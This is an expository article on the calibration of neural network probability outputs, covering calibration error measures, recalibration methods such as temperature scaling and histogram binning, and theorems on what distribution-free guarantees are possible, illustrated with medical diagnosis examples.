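# Verified calibration of neural network predictions: what can be guaranteed and what a guarantee means

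## What calibration means and how neural networks are recalibrated

A probability forecaster is calibrated if about 30% of the events given a probability of 30% happen, and likewise for every other probability the forecaster uses. Meteorologists cared about calibration long before modern neural networks existed, and many textbook examples still come from weather forecasting. It became a concern in machine learning because a neural network that classifies inputs also outputs a number between 0 and 1 for each class, and people tend to read that number as a probability. A doctor might order a biopsy because of it. Whether the number can be interpreted this way is partly an empirical question and partly a mathematical one.

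*Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (Kumar, Liang and Ma, 2019) uses a medical example. Suppose a diagnostic system assigns a 10% probability of cancer to each of 1,000 patients. If the system is calibrated, about 100 of them have cancer. If 250 do, the 10% estimate was too low, and a doctor who relied on it probably ordered too few follow-up tests. Calibration describes the group as a whole and does not identify which patients are ill.

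To make this exact, write X for the input (a scan, say), Y for the outcome, which is 1 if the patient has cancer and 0 if not, and f(X) for the probability the model outputs. The model is perfectly calibrated if

E[Y | f(X)] = f(X).

The left side is the average of Y over all cases that receive the same score. Since Y is either 0 or 1, that average is the fraction of those cases in which the event happens. Cases that share a score may have little else in common. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (Gopalan and Hu, 2025) points out that two calibrated forecasters can therefore put the chance of rain on the same day at 60% and 30% without contradiction, because each groups that day with a different set of other days.

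Gopalan and Hu also explain why anyone who acts on a forecast should want it to be calibrated. Suppose carrying an umbrella on a dry day incurs a loss of 0.1 and getting caught in the rain without one incurs a loss of 0.9. If the probability of rain is p, the average loss is 0.1(1 − p) with the umbrella and 0.9p without it, so carrying it is better when p exceeds 0.1. Someone with a calibrated forecast can apply that rule as though the forecast were the true probability, and no other rule based on the forecast alone gives a lower average loss.

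### Calibration error and its binned estimate

Real models miss the equality, so one needs a measure of how badly. The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average absolute gap between the stated probability and the true frequency:

ECE = E[ |E[Y | f(X)] − f(X)| ].

The squared calibration error averages the square of the same gap, so large gaps count for more. Its square root, which Kumar and colleagues mostly use, is never smaller than the ECE. All of these quantities are defined over the whole population of cases, which nobody observes in full.

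Calibration is hard to measure from a finite sample because most networks are continuous-output models, meaning that their scores can take any value in an interval. A score such as 0.83172 appears once, so the observed frequency among cases with that score is either 0 or 1. The usual solution is to group the scores into bins, compare the mean score with the observed frequency in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the bin's share of the cases. Most papers report this binned calibration error as ECE. Here is the calculation for an invented sample of 1,000 patients and three bins.

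| Scores in the bin | Patients | Mean score | With cancer | Frequency | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1/3 | 600 | 0.10 | 90 | 0.15 | 0.05 | 0.03 |
| 1/3 to 2/3 | 300 | 0.50 | 120 | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.03 |
| 2/3 to 1 | 100 | 0.90 | 70 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.02 |

The last column adds up to 0.08, a binned calibration error of 8%. With squared gaps, the sum is 0.6 × 0.0025 + 0.3 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 0.0085, and its square root is about 0.092. The top bin contributes a quarter of the first sum and nearly half of the second. Errors of opposite sign within a bin cancel, so the binned error can be well below the true ECE.

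### Sharpness and the Brier score

In the table, 280 of the 1,000 patients have cancer. Suppose the rate in the population is also 28%, and a model outputs 0.28 for every patient, whatever the scan looks like. The model is perfectly calibrated, because 28% of the patients who receive its only score have cancer. It is also useless for deciding whom to treat. Valdenegro-Toro (2026), in *Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, describes such degenerate forecasts as ways to cheat calibration.

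What the constant forecast lacks is sharpness, the degree to which predictions separate likely from unlikely cases. The Brier score, which is the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, takes account of both properties. Write C for E[Y | f(X)], the true frequency at a given score. Then

E[(f(X) − Y)²] = E[(f(X) − C)²] + E[(C − Y)²].

(Expanding the square also produces a cross term, which is zero because Y − C averages to zero among cases with the same score.) The first term on the right is the squared calibration error. The second, the sharpness term, is the average of C(1 − C), and it shrinks as the scores better separate likely cases from unlikely ones.

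If we give every patient in the table the mean score of their bin, the model's Brier score is 0.0085 + 0.1695 = 0.178. The constant forecast scores 0 + 0.2016 = 0.2016. Lower is better, so the miscalibrated model beats the constant forecast on this measure. An easy way to improve it further, and the idea behind recalibration, is to replace its outputs of 0.10, 0.50 and 0.90 with 0.15, 0.40 and 0.70. This removes the calibration term of 0.0085 and leaves the sharpness term unchanged.

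### More than two classes

Many networks choose among K classes and output K probabilities that sum to one, and calibration can be defined for them in several ways. The strictest definition requires that, among inputs given the probability vector p, the classes occur with frequencies p. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) gives this as the formal definition but uses top-label calibration as more practical. Top-label calibration concerns only the class with the highest probability. When that probability is 80%, the network should be right 80% of the time. Classwise calibration concerns each class separately. Among inputs given a 10% probability of class k, 10% should belong to class k.

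The choice of calibration definition matters in medicine. Kumar and colleagues imagine a patient for whom a system outputs 50% for a benign tumour, 10% for an aggressive cancer and 40% spread across many other conditions. Top-label calibration applies only to the 50%, though the doctor may well care most about the 10%.

Top-label calibration reduces to the yes-or-no case. Let S be the highest of the K probabilities, and let B be 1 if the network's top class is correct and 0 if it is wrong. Top-label calibration is then E[B | S] = S, the same equation as in the binary case, so every definition, estimator and theorem for binary outcomes applies to the pair (S, B). Classwise calibration likewise splits into K binary problems. Whole-vector calibration does not reduce to binary problems, because it conditions on all K probabilities at once.

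Error figures for different versions of calibration are not comparable. In *Order-Preserving Calibration with Input-Dependent Monotone Logit Maps*, Zhan and Shen (2026) measured a top-label error of 12.80% and a classwise error of 0.0393% for the same network on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The classwise error is much smaller because it is averaged over all the classes, and most of the class probabilities are close to zero, where they are nearly right.

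### How recalibration works

Recalibration leaves the trained network f unchanged and fits a small function g that maps its scores to better probabilities. Developers need three separate sets of labelled cases: training data to set the network's weights, recalibration data to fit g, and audit data used only to measure the calibration of the finished model g(f(X)). In *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017) split each of the small-image collections CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 into 45,000 images for training, 5,000 for recalibration and 10,000 for the audit.

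The training data are unsuitable for fitting g because a large network gets almost all of them right, which makes even extreme confidence look justified. Measuring error on the recalibration data has a similar flaw, since g has already been fitted to the random variation in that sample. The scheme also assumes that all three sets come from the same distribution.

Four methods of fitting g are common in the literature. Two work on the logit, the number z that a network computes before a final function maps it to a value between 0 and 1. In the binary case that function is the sigmoid, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Platt scaling, which John Platt devised for an older kind of classifier, replaces σ(z) with σ(az + b) and picks the a and b that make the recalibration labels most likely.

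Temperature scaling is a simplified version for many classes. It divides all K logits by one positive number T, the temperature, before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. For logits of 2, 1 and 0, the top class gets a probability of 0.67 at T = 1, 0.51 at T = 2 and 0.87 at T = 0.5. A temperature above 1 therefore corrects overconfidence, and one below 1 corrects underconfidence. The order of the classes doesn't change, so the network's accuracy stays the same.

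Histogram binning divides the range of scores into intervals instead of fitting a formula. For a new case, it outputs the observed frequency among the recalibration cases in the same interval. This is the repair suggested above for the three-bin table, and the resulting model has only as many distinct outputs as bins. Isotonic regression also fits a step function, but it learns the positions of the steps from the data and requires that the function never decrease, so a higher score never leads to a lower probability. Among such functions, it fits the one with the smallest squared error on the recalibration data.

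To use either step-function method with K classes, one usually fits a separate map for each class against the rest and rescales the results. This can change which class has the highest predicted probability. In Zhan and Shen's experiments, histogram binning raised the error rate on ImageNet from 17.74% to 19.86%.

### Are neural networks calibrated?

A 2005 study found that neural networks typically gave well-calibrated probabilities on yes-or-no tasks. Interest in calibration grew rapidly after Guo and colleagues found that the networks of 2017 were not well calibrated. On CIFAR-100, a 5-layer network with a 1990s design had a binned calibration error of 4.85%. A 110-layer ResNet was much more accurate, but it was overconfident and had a calibration error of 16.53%. Calibration errors between 4% and 10% were typical across their image and text datasets.

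They linked the problem to deeper and wider networks and to weaker regularization (the penalties that keep a network from fitting its training data too closely), but did not claim to have shown causation. Their explanation is that once a network classifies nearly all its training cases correctly, it can lower its training loss further only by becoming more confident. In one training run, the error rate on test images kept falling, from 29% to 27%, while the probabilities got worse.

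Temperature scaling, which has one parameter, reduced the 110-layer network's calibration error to 1.26%. Matrix scaling, which fits a full K × K matrix to the logits, instead raised the error to 25.49%, because 5,000 images are far too few to fit that many parameters. Zhan and Shen's tests nine years later allow a rough comparison.

| Binned top-label error | Before | Temperature scaling | Histogram binning | Isotonic regression |
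|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-110 (Guo and colleagues) | 16.53% | 1.26% | 2.66% | 4.99% |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-50 (Zhan and Shen) | 11.77% | 4.44% | 6.53% | 6.17% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 (Guo and colleagues) | 5.48% | 1.86% | 4.36% | 4.77% |
| ImageNet, ResNet-152 (Zhan and Shen) | 12.80% | 3.97% | 4.50% | 3.32% |

The comparison is rough because Guo and colleagues used 15 bins and Zhan and Shen used 10. But the two ImageNet rows show very different errors before recalibration for the same architecture, probably because the copies were trained differently. Temperature scaling is also no longer the best method in every case. Zhan and Shen's method, which gives each input its own increasing map of the logits, reached an error of 0.39% on ImageNet.

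The claim that accurate modern networks are generally overconfident has not held up. Minderer and colleagues compared 180 image classifiers and found several recent families that were both highly accurate and well calibrated, although larger models within a family tended to be slightly worse calibrated. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) then found that a still newer group of image models was underconfident. One of them, ConvNeXt, had an accuracy of 86.2% and a calibration error of 9.4%, which temperature scaling reduced to 1.6%. An older Vision Transformer was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its calibration error was 3.8% before scaling. On four medical image collections the ranking changed, and convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt were better calibrated.

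Two medical studies from 2026 also report underconfidence. In *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models for Explainable Brain Tumor MRI* (2026), the networks were trained with label smoothing, which replaces the target probability of 1 for the correct class with a slightly lower value, and every fitted temperature fell between 0.58 and 0.68. Temperature scaling halved one network's binned error, from 6.2% to 3.1%. But the Brier score on the test set stayed the same or got slightly worse across the networks, so a drop in binned error does not by itself show that the probabilities improved. For cervical cell images, *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance* (2026) reports temperatures of about 0.25 for two of three networks. This was the lowest value the search allowed, so the best temperature may have been lower.

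*The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that the further training that turned Mistral-Nemo-12B from a raw text predictor into an assistant raised its calibration error on factual questions from 1.7% to 26.4%. In *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a test of 15 leading language models, the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, and newer models were not always better calibrated than older ones. Since neither accuracy nor release date reliably predicts calibration, somebody has to check each model on the data where people will use it.

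### What "well calibrated" can mean

A vendor who calls a model well calibrated usually means that someone computed a binned calibration error on a test set and got a small number. Every figure in the table of methods above was computed this way. The result depends on which patients are in the test set and how wide the bins are, and on its own it puts no limit on the true calibration error.

Kumar and colleagues provide another kind of evidence, a theorem about a recalibration method that fits a Platt-style map and then bins its outputs. Under some regularity conditions on the chosen family of maps, and given enough recalibration data, the squared calibration error is, with high probability, at most twice that of the best map in the family plus a small tolerance. This guarantee requires no later measurement. But nobody knows the best map's error, and the amount of data needed depends on a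 constant whose value the theorem does not give, so a hospital using the method could not get a numerical bound for its own model from the theorem alone.

The hospital needs a certificate, which is a computed upper bound on the error that holds under stated conditions. An example is "with 95% confidence, the ECE of this model on patients like ours is at most 3%." The hospital can compute the bound from fresh audit data, allowing for sampling error, or from a theorem about the method if every quantity in the theorem is known. For an audit, 95% confidence means that if the hospital repeated the audit many times, the bound would fall below the true error at most 5% of the time. The certificate also applies only to "patients like ours", a condition that a new scanner or a different mix of patients can violate.

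## Why continuous scores defeat both measurement and guarantees

A hospital that wants a certificate for its model needs an upper bound on the model's true calibration error. The binned calibration error is easy to compute, but, leaving sampling noise aside, it is a lower bound.

### How much error bins can hide

Kumar and colleagues prove the inequality in a few lines. Write C, as before, for the true frequency at a given score, so that the gap at that score is f(X) − C. Within a bin, the binned error averages the gaps and then takes the absolute value, while the ECE takes absolute values and then averages. Averaging before taking the absolute value lets positive and negative gaps cancel, so it never gives the larger number:

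|E[f(X) − C | bin]| ≤ E[ |f(X) − C| | bin ].

The binned calibration error is at most the ECE when each bin's error is weighted by its share of the cases. The same holds for squared errors. Splitting a bin never lowers the binned error, so finer bins give a lower bound that is at least as tight.

Kumar and colleagues also construct a case in which binning leaves an error of nearly 0.5 undetected. Suppose all scores are spread evenly between 0.49 and 0.51, and an auditor uses ten bins of equal width. Scores from 0.49 to 0.50 fall in one bin and have a mean of 0.495. Let the event always happen for the lowest-scoring 49.5% of these cases and never for the rest, so that the observed frequency in the bin equals the mean score. In the next bin, where the mean is 0.505, let the event happen for only the lowest-scoring 50.5%. The binned error is then 0. But at every score the true frequency is either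 0 or 1 while the model outputs about 0.5, so the true error is at least 0.49. The same construction works against any other set of bins chosen beforehand.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether binning understates the calibration error of real networks. They used VGG16, an image classifier with 64.3% accuracy on ImageNet. They fitted Platt scaling on 20,000 images, used another 5,000 to choose bins with equal numbers of images, and measured the top-label calibration error on the remaining 25,000. With 15 bins, as Guo and colleagues had used, the root of the squared calibration error was about 0.02. With finer bins it was at least twice as high. The binned ECE also rose on ImageNet as they added bins. On CIFAR-10 the ECE results were inconclusive, because the network's error was small and the audit set had only 8,000 images.

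Some of the increase on ImageNet may be noise. In a finite sample, the observed frequency in a bin differs a little from the true one, which adds about C(1 − C)/n per bin to the squared error, where n is the number of audit cases. With 100 bins and 25,000 images, a perfectly calibrated model could show a squared error of up to 0.001, or a root-mean-square error of about 0.03. A correction for this bias exists, but Kumar and colleagues do not state whether they applied it in this experiment. Using more bins therefore reduces the cancellation of gaps, which can make a binned estimate too low, but increases the noise, which can make it too high.

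Lee, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove in *T-Cal* that no method that avoids bins can reliably detect miscalibration in general. They consider any test that raises a false alarm on a calibrated model with probability at most α. If we assume only that the calibration curve (C as a function of the score) is continuous, then at every sample size the test's worst-case chance of missing an error of 0.1 is at least 1 − α. A test that ignores the data and raises the alarm at random with probability α does just as well in the worst case. This is because a continuous curve can swing above and below the calibrated line many times between one observed score and the next, so that the outcomes in the sample look like those of a calibrated model. The argument also works for constants other than 0.1.

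### From a calibration guarantee to an interval that must contain the outcome

A theorem about the recalibration method itself would make the audit unnecessary. In *Distribution-free binary classification*, Gupta, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2020) found that no such theorem is possible for one-to-one maps without assumptions about the distribution, provided the underlying model has continuous scores. A map is one-to-one if different scores always get different outputs, as they do in Platt scaling and two-class temperature scaling.

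Their notion of a guarantee involves a tolerance ε and a failure rate α. It requires that, with probability at least 1 − α,

|E[Y | g(f(X))] − g(f(X))| ≤ ε.

The probability is taken over the random draws of both the recalibration data and the new case. The guarantee is distribution-free if it holds for every distribution.

Such a guarantee immediately gives a confidence interval. If the output is 0.70 and ε is 0.05, the interval from 0.65 to 0.75 contains the true frequency, except with probability α. Because g is one-to-one, the cases that share an output are exactly the cases that share a score, so E[Y | g(f(X))] equals E[Y | f(X)]. We therefore have an interval of width 2ε for the true frequency at the original score. (One can also go the other way. Given confidence intervals for E[Y | f(X)], a model that outputs their midpoints is calibrated with a tolerance of half the widest interval.)

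If scores are continuous, a distribution-free interval must contain both the true frequency and the outcome, which is 0 or 1.

To see why, suppose we have a list of a billion patients from the real population, each with a recorded outcome and a different score. We can treat this list as a population of its own and pick patients from it at random. In this artificial population, each score belongs to one patient, so the true frequency at that score is that patient's outcome. The guarantee holds for every distribution, including this one, so the interval must contain that outcome with probability at least 1 − α.

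But suppose a hospital draws 1,000 recalibration cases and one new case from the list. The chance of drawing anybody twice is about 0.05%, and without a repeat the data have the same distribution as data from the real population. The interval must therefore contain the outcome in the real population with the same probability, to within about 0.05%, and a longer list makes this difference as small as we like. Keeping whichever of the values 0 and 1 lie inside the interval then gives a prediction set, which is a set of possible answers that contains the true one with probability at least 1 − α.

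Now suppose that, in the real population, the event is a fair coin toss at every score. The interval contains 0.5 with probability at least 1 − α, and it contains the outcome with probability at least 1 − α. Both happen together with probability at least 1 − 2α. An interval that contains 0.5 and also 0 or 1 is at least 0.5 wide, so the average width is at least

0.5 × (1 − 2α) = 0.5 − α.

The calibration guarantee gave an interval of width 2ε, so 2ε ≥ 0.5 − α. With α = 0.1, the tolerance ε is at least 0.2. If the model outputs 70%, the hospital would know only that the true frequency is probably between 50% and 90%, and more recalibration data would not narrow the range.

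In fact 0.2 is too low. The intervals all have the same width, 2ε, and an interval narrower than 1 cannot contain both 0 and 1. It would miss the outcome of a fair coin toss at least half the time, but the guarantee allows misses only 10% of the time. So the same argument requires a tolerance of at least 0.5, which a model can achieve without any data by outputting 50% for every patient.

### Intervals for individual probabilities

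The step from the true frequency to the outcome goes back to Barber (2020), *Is distribution-free inference possible for binary regression?*, which credits a closely related result from 2005. Barber considers a stronger goal than calibration, a confidence interval for P(Y = 1 | X), the probability of the event given all the model's inputs for a patient. The interval only has to be right on average over patients, which is a weak requirement, but Barber still proves a lower bound on its average length that does not depend on the sample size. If the probability is the same for every patient and the confidence level is 90%, the formula gives these values.

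| True probability for every patient | Minimum average length of the interval |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.90 |
| 20% | 0.75 |
| 10% | 0.50 |
| 2% | 0.10 |

To understand the entry for 50%, suppose each patient had a hidden probability, spread evenly between 0 and 1. If no patient appears twice, the data would look just like fair coin tosses. A valid interval must therefore contain a probability that could be anywhere between 0 and 1, so it needs an average length of 0.9 to succeed 90% of the time. Rare events allow shorter intervals because an interval that starts at 0 already contains most outcomes. But a length of 0.10 is still five times the 2% that the hospital wants to know.

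Barber's bound applies to every distribution in which no single value of X has positive probability, whereas Gupta and colleagues show only that a guarantee fails for at least one distribution. If a method's intervals are valid for all distributions, they cannot be short, even when the true probability is 50% for every patient and the hospital has millions of cases. Barber also constructs a method whose intervals approach the bound in average length whenever P(Y = 1 | X) can be learned from enough data, so there is little room for improvement.

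### A low ECE requires few output values

Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025) show in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?* that continuous recalibration maps mostly fail to avoid this problem, even when they are not one-to-one. They consider any procedure that takes n labelled cases and returns a model whose ECE, for every distribution, is at most c with probability at least 1 − δ. If c and δ are small and the outcomes are reasonably unpredictable, the returned model must usually assign most cases one of at most n² different values. Its output is a step function almost everywhere, so a strictly increasing curve such as Platt scaling cannot have this guarantee.

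"Few" is relative here, since n² is 25 million with 5,000 cases. The theorem is also uninformative unless c + δ + 1/n is below about 0.046, even when the outcomes are coin tosses. It therefore doesn't by itself exclude a guarantee at 95% confidence, for which δ alone is 0.05. It does imply that a procedure whose guaranteed ECE and failure rate both shrink towards zero must give up continuous outputs.

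Rossellini and colleagues also show that if a low ECE can't be guaranteed for continuous scores, it can't be reliably tested for either. If a test could reliably determine from a sample whether any given model's ECE is at most c, a developer could train a model on half the data, test it on the other half, and predict the overall event rate for everybody if the model failed. This procedure would guarantee a low ECE and still return a continuous-output model whenever that model passed. The theorem rules this out for small c and δ, so no such test can exist.

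### What the theorems leave open

The proofs rely on distributions in which the true frequency jumps between 0 and 1 from one score to the next. We have little reason to expect a network that reads scans to behave like that, so the proofs don't show that Platt scaling works badly on real networks.

Lee and colleagues provide some evidence from nine Platt-scaled image classifiers, using a test that assumes a smooth calibration curve. The test detected no miscalibration in the three networks trained on CIFAR-100 but did detect it in the other six, three trained on CIFAR-10 and three on ImageNet. All nine had a binned ECE between 1.3% and 2.3%. Scaling had left errors that were detectable with thousands of images, but if the true curves are fairly smooth, those errors are far below the worst-case 20% or 50%.

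In *Measuring Uncertainty Calibration*, Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues (2025) compared estimators on four artificial calibration curves whose true error they knew. The ordinary binned ECE was highly competitive on three, but on the fourth its estimate stayed far from the true value however many cases they added. An auditor who sees only a sample of scores and outcomes doesn't know which kind of curve the model has.

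Platt scaling can also fail simply because the true curve may not have the shape that the method fits. Rossellini and colleagues give an example in which the model outputs only 0, 0.25, 0.5 and 1, each equally often, and the fitted curve misses the true frequencies even with infinite data. Because each score recurs, an auditor could easily discover this error by counting how often the outcome occurs at each score. The same kind of error is harder to establish with continuous scores.

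### Smoothness assumptions

Estimating the ECE becomes possible again if the calibration curve cannot change too quickly. This is usually stated as a Lipschitz condition, which means that when the score changes by some amount, the true frequency changes by at most L times as much. The gap f(X) − C can then vary by at most (L + 1)w within a bin of width w. Positive and negative gaps cancel most when half the cases in the bin have a gap of (L + 1)w/2 and the other half have a gap of −(L + 1)w/2, so binning understates the error by at most (L + 1)w/2. For L = 2, this is 0.1 with 15 equal-width bins and 0.015 with 100. Adding this amount and an allowance for sampling noise to the measured binned error gives an upper bound on the ECE.

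Lee and colleagues assume Hölder continuity, which allows both Lipschitz curves and rougher ones. Under this assumption, miscalibration can be detected once it is large enough. For a yes-or-no outcome and a Lipschitz curve, the smallest detectable error shrinks in proportion to n^(−2/5), where n is the number of data points, so ten times as much data reduces it by a factor of about 2.5.

A weaker assumption is bounded variation, which limits the total distance the curve travels up and down but allows sudden jumps. Ciosek and colleagues derive an upper bound on the ECE from it. A curve that never decreases travels a total distance of at most 1, so it is enough to assume that a higher score never means a lower risk. This assumption is plausible for a trained classifier, because training rewards higher scores for positive cases. It also excludes the 0.49 example, in which the event happens at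 the lower scores in each bin and not at the higher ones.

No finite sample can confirm these assumptions, however plausible they are, because the curve could take any shape between two observed scores. Ciosek and colleagues point out that bounded variation would remain unverifiable even if the auditor saw the exact true frequency at each observed score. The auditor also cannot simply use the data to determine how smooth the curve is. As Barber recounts from earlier work in statistics, if a confidence interval at a given point is valid for the roughest curve under consideration, it cannot become shorter when the actual curve is smoother. An interval that has to be valid at most points, though not necessarily all, can adapt, but only up to twice the smoothness initially assumed.

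The case for smoothness must therefore come from knowledge of the model and the task. Lee and colleagues outline such a case for image classifiers, assuming that the network is sufficiently differentiable, that each image has only one correct label, and that the boundaries between classes are not too jagged. They consider the first two assumptions reasonable for common networks and clean image collections, but call the third essentially unverifiable. The second is also doubtful for medical outcomes, since two patients with identical scans can fare differently. Lee and colleagues expect the smoothness condition to fail badly for some other models, such as decision trees trained on discrete features.

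Researchers still rely on such assumptions. *Smoothed Elicitation Complexity for Approximate Γ-calibration of Discrete Classification Tasks* (2026) uses a Lipschitz condition to bound the calibration error of rounded predictions, and notes that the bound may be vacuous without that condition. Kumar and colleagues object to untestable assumptions like this one and argue that the final model's error should be measurable from data.

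A developer can limit the slope of the calibration curve by changing the model. Ciosek and colleagues add a small random amount to each score, which smooths the curve by construction. A perturbation of about 0.016 kept the slope from exceeding 32 and barely reduced the ability of three test classifiers to rank positive cases above negative ones. But 32 is still steep enough that, by the formula above, limiting the hidden error to 0.01 would take about 1,650 bins. Even with their more efficient estimator, Ciosek and colleagues needed about 10 million labelled cases to certify the ECE to within 0.01 or 0.02, and few hospitals have that many. Replacing continuous scores with a limited number of output values requires fewer labelled cases, which is why Gupta and colleagues recommend some form of binning as the last step of recalibration.

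## Recalibration methods that come with a guarantee

Histogram binning is the simplest recalibration method with a distribution-free guarantee. Its model has only as many outputs as there are bins, so a hospital can collect many cases for each output and estimate the true frequency by counting. With equal-count bins (also called uniform-mass bins), the method works as follows:

1. Split the recalibration data at random into two parts.
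2. Sort the first part by score, and choose boundaries that divide it into B groups of equal size.
3. Assign each case in the second part to the bin that contains its score, and compute the fraction of cases in each bin in which the event happened.
4. For a new patient, find the bin that contains the score and output that bin's fraction.

Bins of equal width would also work in principle, but some might contain only a few cases, which would make their fractions unreliable. The guarantee does not depend on the quality of the network. If the scores are unrelated to the disease, every bin's output will be close to the overall rate.

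### How far off a bin can be

Gupta and colleagues bound the error in all the bins at once. Take a bin with N cases from the second part of the data, and let V be the variance of their outcomes, which is q(1 − q) if the observed frequency is q. With probability at least 1 − α, the true frequency in every bin differs from the observed one by at most

√(2V ln(3B/α)/N) + 3 ln(3B/α)/N.

Here B is the number of bins, ln is the natural logarithm, and α is the allowed probability that the bound fails in at least one bin. N and V can differ from bin to bin. The bound assumes only that the recalibration cases and future patients are independent draws from the same distribution. The hospital knows every quantity in the formula, so it can certify from the recalibration data alone that the finished model's ECE is at most the largest of these margins.

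Suppose there are ten bins with 1,000 cases each, and α = 0.1. Then ln(3B/α) = ln 300, or about 5.70. For a bin with an observed frequency of 50%, V is 0.25 and the margin is 0.0534 + 0.0171, or about 7.1 percentage points. For a bin with an observed frequency of 2%, V is 0.0196 and the margin is 0.0150 + 0.0171, or about 3.2 points, which is smaller but exceeds the observed frequency itself. The hospital knows only that the true risk is between 0 and 5.2%, which doesn't help a doctor who orders a biopsy when the risk is above 3%. Reducing the margin to half a point would require about 15,000 cases in that bin alone.

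Part of the problem is that the formula's second term doesn't depend on the observed frequency, so even a bin with no cancers has a margin of 1.7 points. The exact binomial interval, which Charles Clopper and Egon Pearson published in 1934, makes better use of the same data. It contains every candidate frequency that would make both a count at least as high as the observed one and a count at least as low reasonably probable. To cover ten bins at once with α = 0.1, we allow each bin a failure rate of 1%, or 0.5% on each side.

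| Events among 1,000 cases | Interval from the formula | Exact binomial interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 to 1.7% | 0 to 0.5% |
| 20 | 0 to 5.2% | 1.0% to 3.4% |
| 500 | 43% to 57% | 46% to 54% |

The exact interval for the 2% bin excludes zero, but its upper end is still more than three times its lower end, because 20 cancers are too few to estimate the rate precisely.

### Binning without splitting the data

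Gupta and Ramdas (2021), in *Distribution-free calibration guarantees for histogram binning without sample splitting*, show that the hospital can set the bin boundaries and estimate the frequencies without splitting its recalibration data, if it leaves the few cases that define the boundaries out of the frequency estimates. If the same cases determined both, the outcomes in a bin might no longer be independent draws, as the bounds above assume.

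To see why, suppose the hospital has 2,001 cases and wants two bins. It sorts the cases by score and uses the middle score, say 0.12, as the boundary. Given this boundary, the 1,000 cases below it have the same distribution as 1,000 fresh, independent draws from patients with scores below 0.12. We learn from the boundary that exactly 1,000 cases scored below it, but nothing else about their scores or which of those patients have cancer. The same holds above the boundary. The hospital leaves only the middle case out of the averages, because that case set the boundary. With B bins, it leaves out B − 1 cases instead of half of them.

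The argument works because the boundaries depend only on the scores. It would fail if the boundaries also depended on the outcomes, as they do in isotonic regression.

With n recalibration cases in total, Gupta and Ramdas prove that, with probability at least 1 − α, every output is within

√( ln(2B/α) / (2(n/B − 1)) )

of the true frequency, where n/B is rounded down. With 10,000 cases, ten bins and α = 0.1, this is 5.1 percentage points. The formula ignores V, so it gives the same margin for rare events as for common ones. But the outcomes in each bin are independent draws, so the exact binomial interval is valid here too. The ECE is usually much smaller than the error in the worst bin. For a slightly randomized version of the method, Gupta and Ramdas show that its average over repeated draws of the recalibration data is at most about √(B/2n), or 2.2% in this example.

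With ten bins, the earlier theorem for split data requires about 17,500 cases to put the output for a randomly chosen new patient within 10 percentage points of the true frequency with probability 90%. The new theorem, which doesn't require splitting, needs about 1,500, or 2,900 if every output must be that accurate at once. In an experiment with records of credit-card defaults, 1,000 cases were enough with splitting and 500 without. Splitting therefore roughly doubles the data needed, and most of the difference between 17,500 and 1,500 comes from the earlier theorem's looser proof.

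In the same experiment, isotonic regression and equal-width bins did well for a randomly chosen case but badly when every output had to be accurate, because some of their bins contained few cases. As rough guidance, Gupta and Ramdas suggest 5 bins for 1,000 recalibration cases, 10 for 5,000 and 22 for 20,000.

### Fitting a curve before binning

Histogram binning estimates each bin's output separately, so with B bins it needs on the order of B/ε² labeled cases to reach a root-mean-square calibration error of ε. Platt scaling needs only about 1/ε² to get close to the best curve in its family, because it uses all the data to fit two parameters. But its outputs are continuous, which rules out a distribution-free guarantee.

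The scaling-binning calibrator of Kumar and colleagues combines scaling and binning in three steps, each using a separate part of the recalibration data. It first fits a curve g, such as a Platt-style sigmoid, by minimizing the squared error on the first part. It then chooses B bins that each contain the same number of g values from the second part. Finally, it averages the g values from the third part in each bin and outputs that average for every new case in the bin. Only the first step uses labels, whereas histogram binning outputs the average label in each bin.

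The third step needs little data because the fitted values in a bin are close together. In a bin that runs from 0.40 to 0.45 and contains 100 cases, the labels are zeros and ones, so their average has a standard error of about 0.05. The fitted values all lie within 0.05 of one another, so the standard error of their average is at most 0.0025.

The saving comes from averaging fitted values instead of labels. Averaging labels adds at most 1/(4n) per bin to the squared calibration error, where n is now the number of cases used in this step, so the total over B bins is at most B/(4n). Averaging fitted values adds at most w²/(4n) for a bin of width w. The widths add up to at most 1, so the total is at most 1/(4n) however many bins there are. Ignoring logarithms and constants, the calibrator therefore needs 1/ε² + B cases. For 100 bins and ε = 0.02, that is 2,600, compared with 250,000 for histogram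 binning. These figures show how the requirements grow and are not actual sample sizes.

Kumar and colleagues compared the scaling-binning calibrator with histogram binning on image classifiers, using 1,000 recalibration images and repeating each experiment 100 times. On CIFAR-10, with each class recalibrated separately and 100 bins per class, the scaling-binning calibrator had a 35% lower calibration error. On ImageNet, its top-label error with 100 bins was nearly five times lower. In simulations with 2,000 cases, increasing the number of bins from 5 to 20 multiplied the squared error of histogram binning by 3.7 but barely changed that of the scaling-binning calibrator.

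These settings are hard for histogram binning because 1,000 images in 100 bins leave only ten per bin. With few bins, histogram binning had the lower top-label error on CIFAR-10, and the two methods were about equal on ImageNet. On the credit data, Gupta and Ramdas found that histogram binning with ten bins did better once it had 7,000 cases. In their experiments, Kumar and colleagues used the same images for all three steps because this worked better. Their theorem assumes separate data, so it doesn't strictly apply to these results.

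### What the scaling-binning theorem leaves out

The theorem guarantees that, with high probability, the squared calibration error is at most twice that of the best curve in the family, plus ε². This requires at least c(B log B + (log B)/ε²) cases for some constant c. Every curve in the family must be one-to-one and have a fixed number of parameters. The fitted parameters must also converge to a unique best choice as the data grow, and the squared error must depend smoothly on the parameters.

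The value of c is unknown because the proof relies on a limit theorem about fitted parameters, which doesn't establish how many cases are enough. Kumar and colleagues list a version with explicit sample sizes as an open problem.

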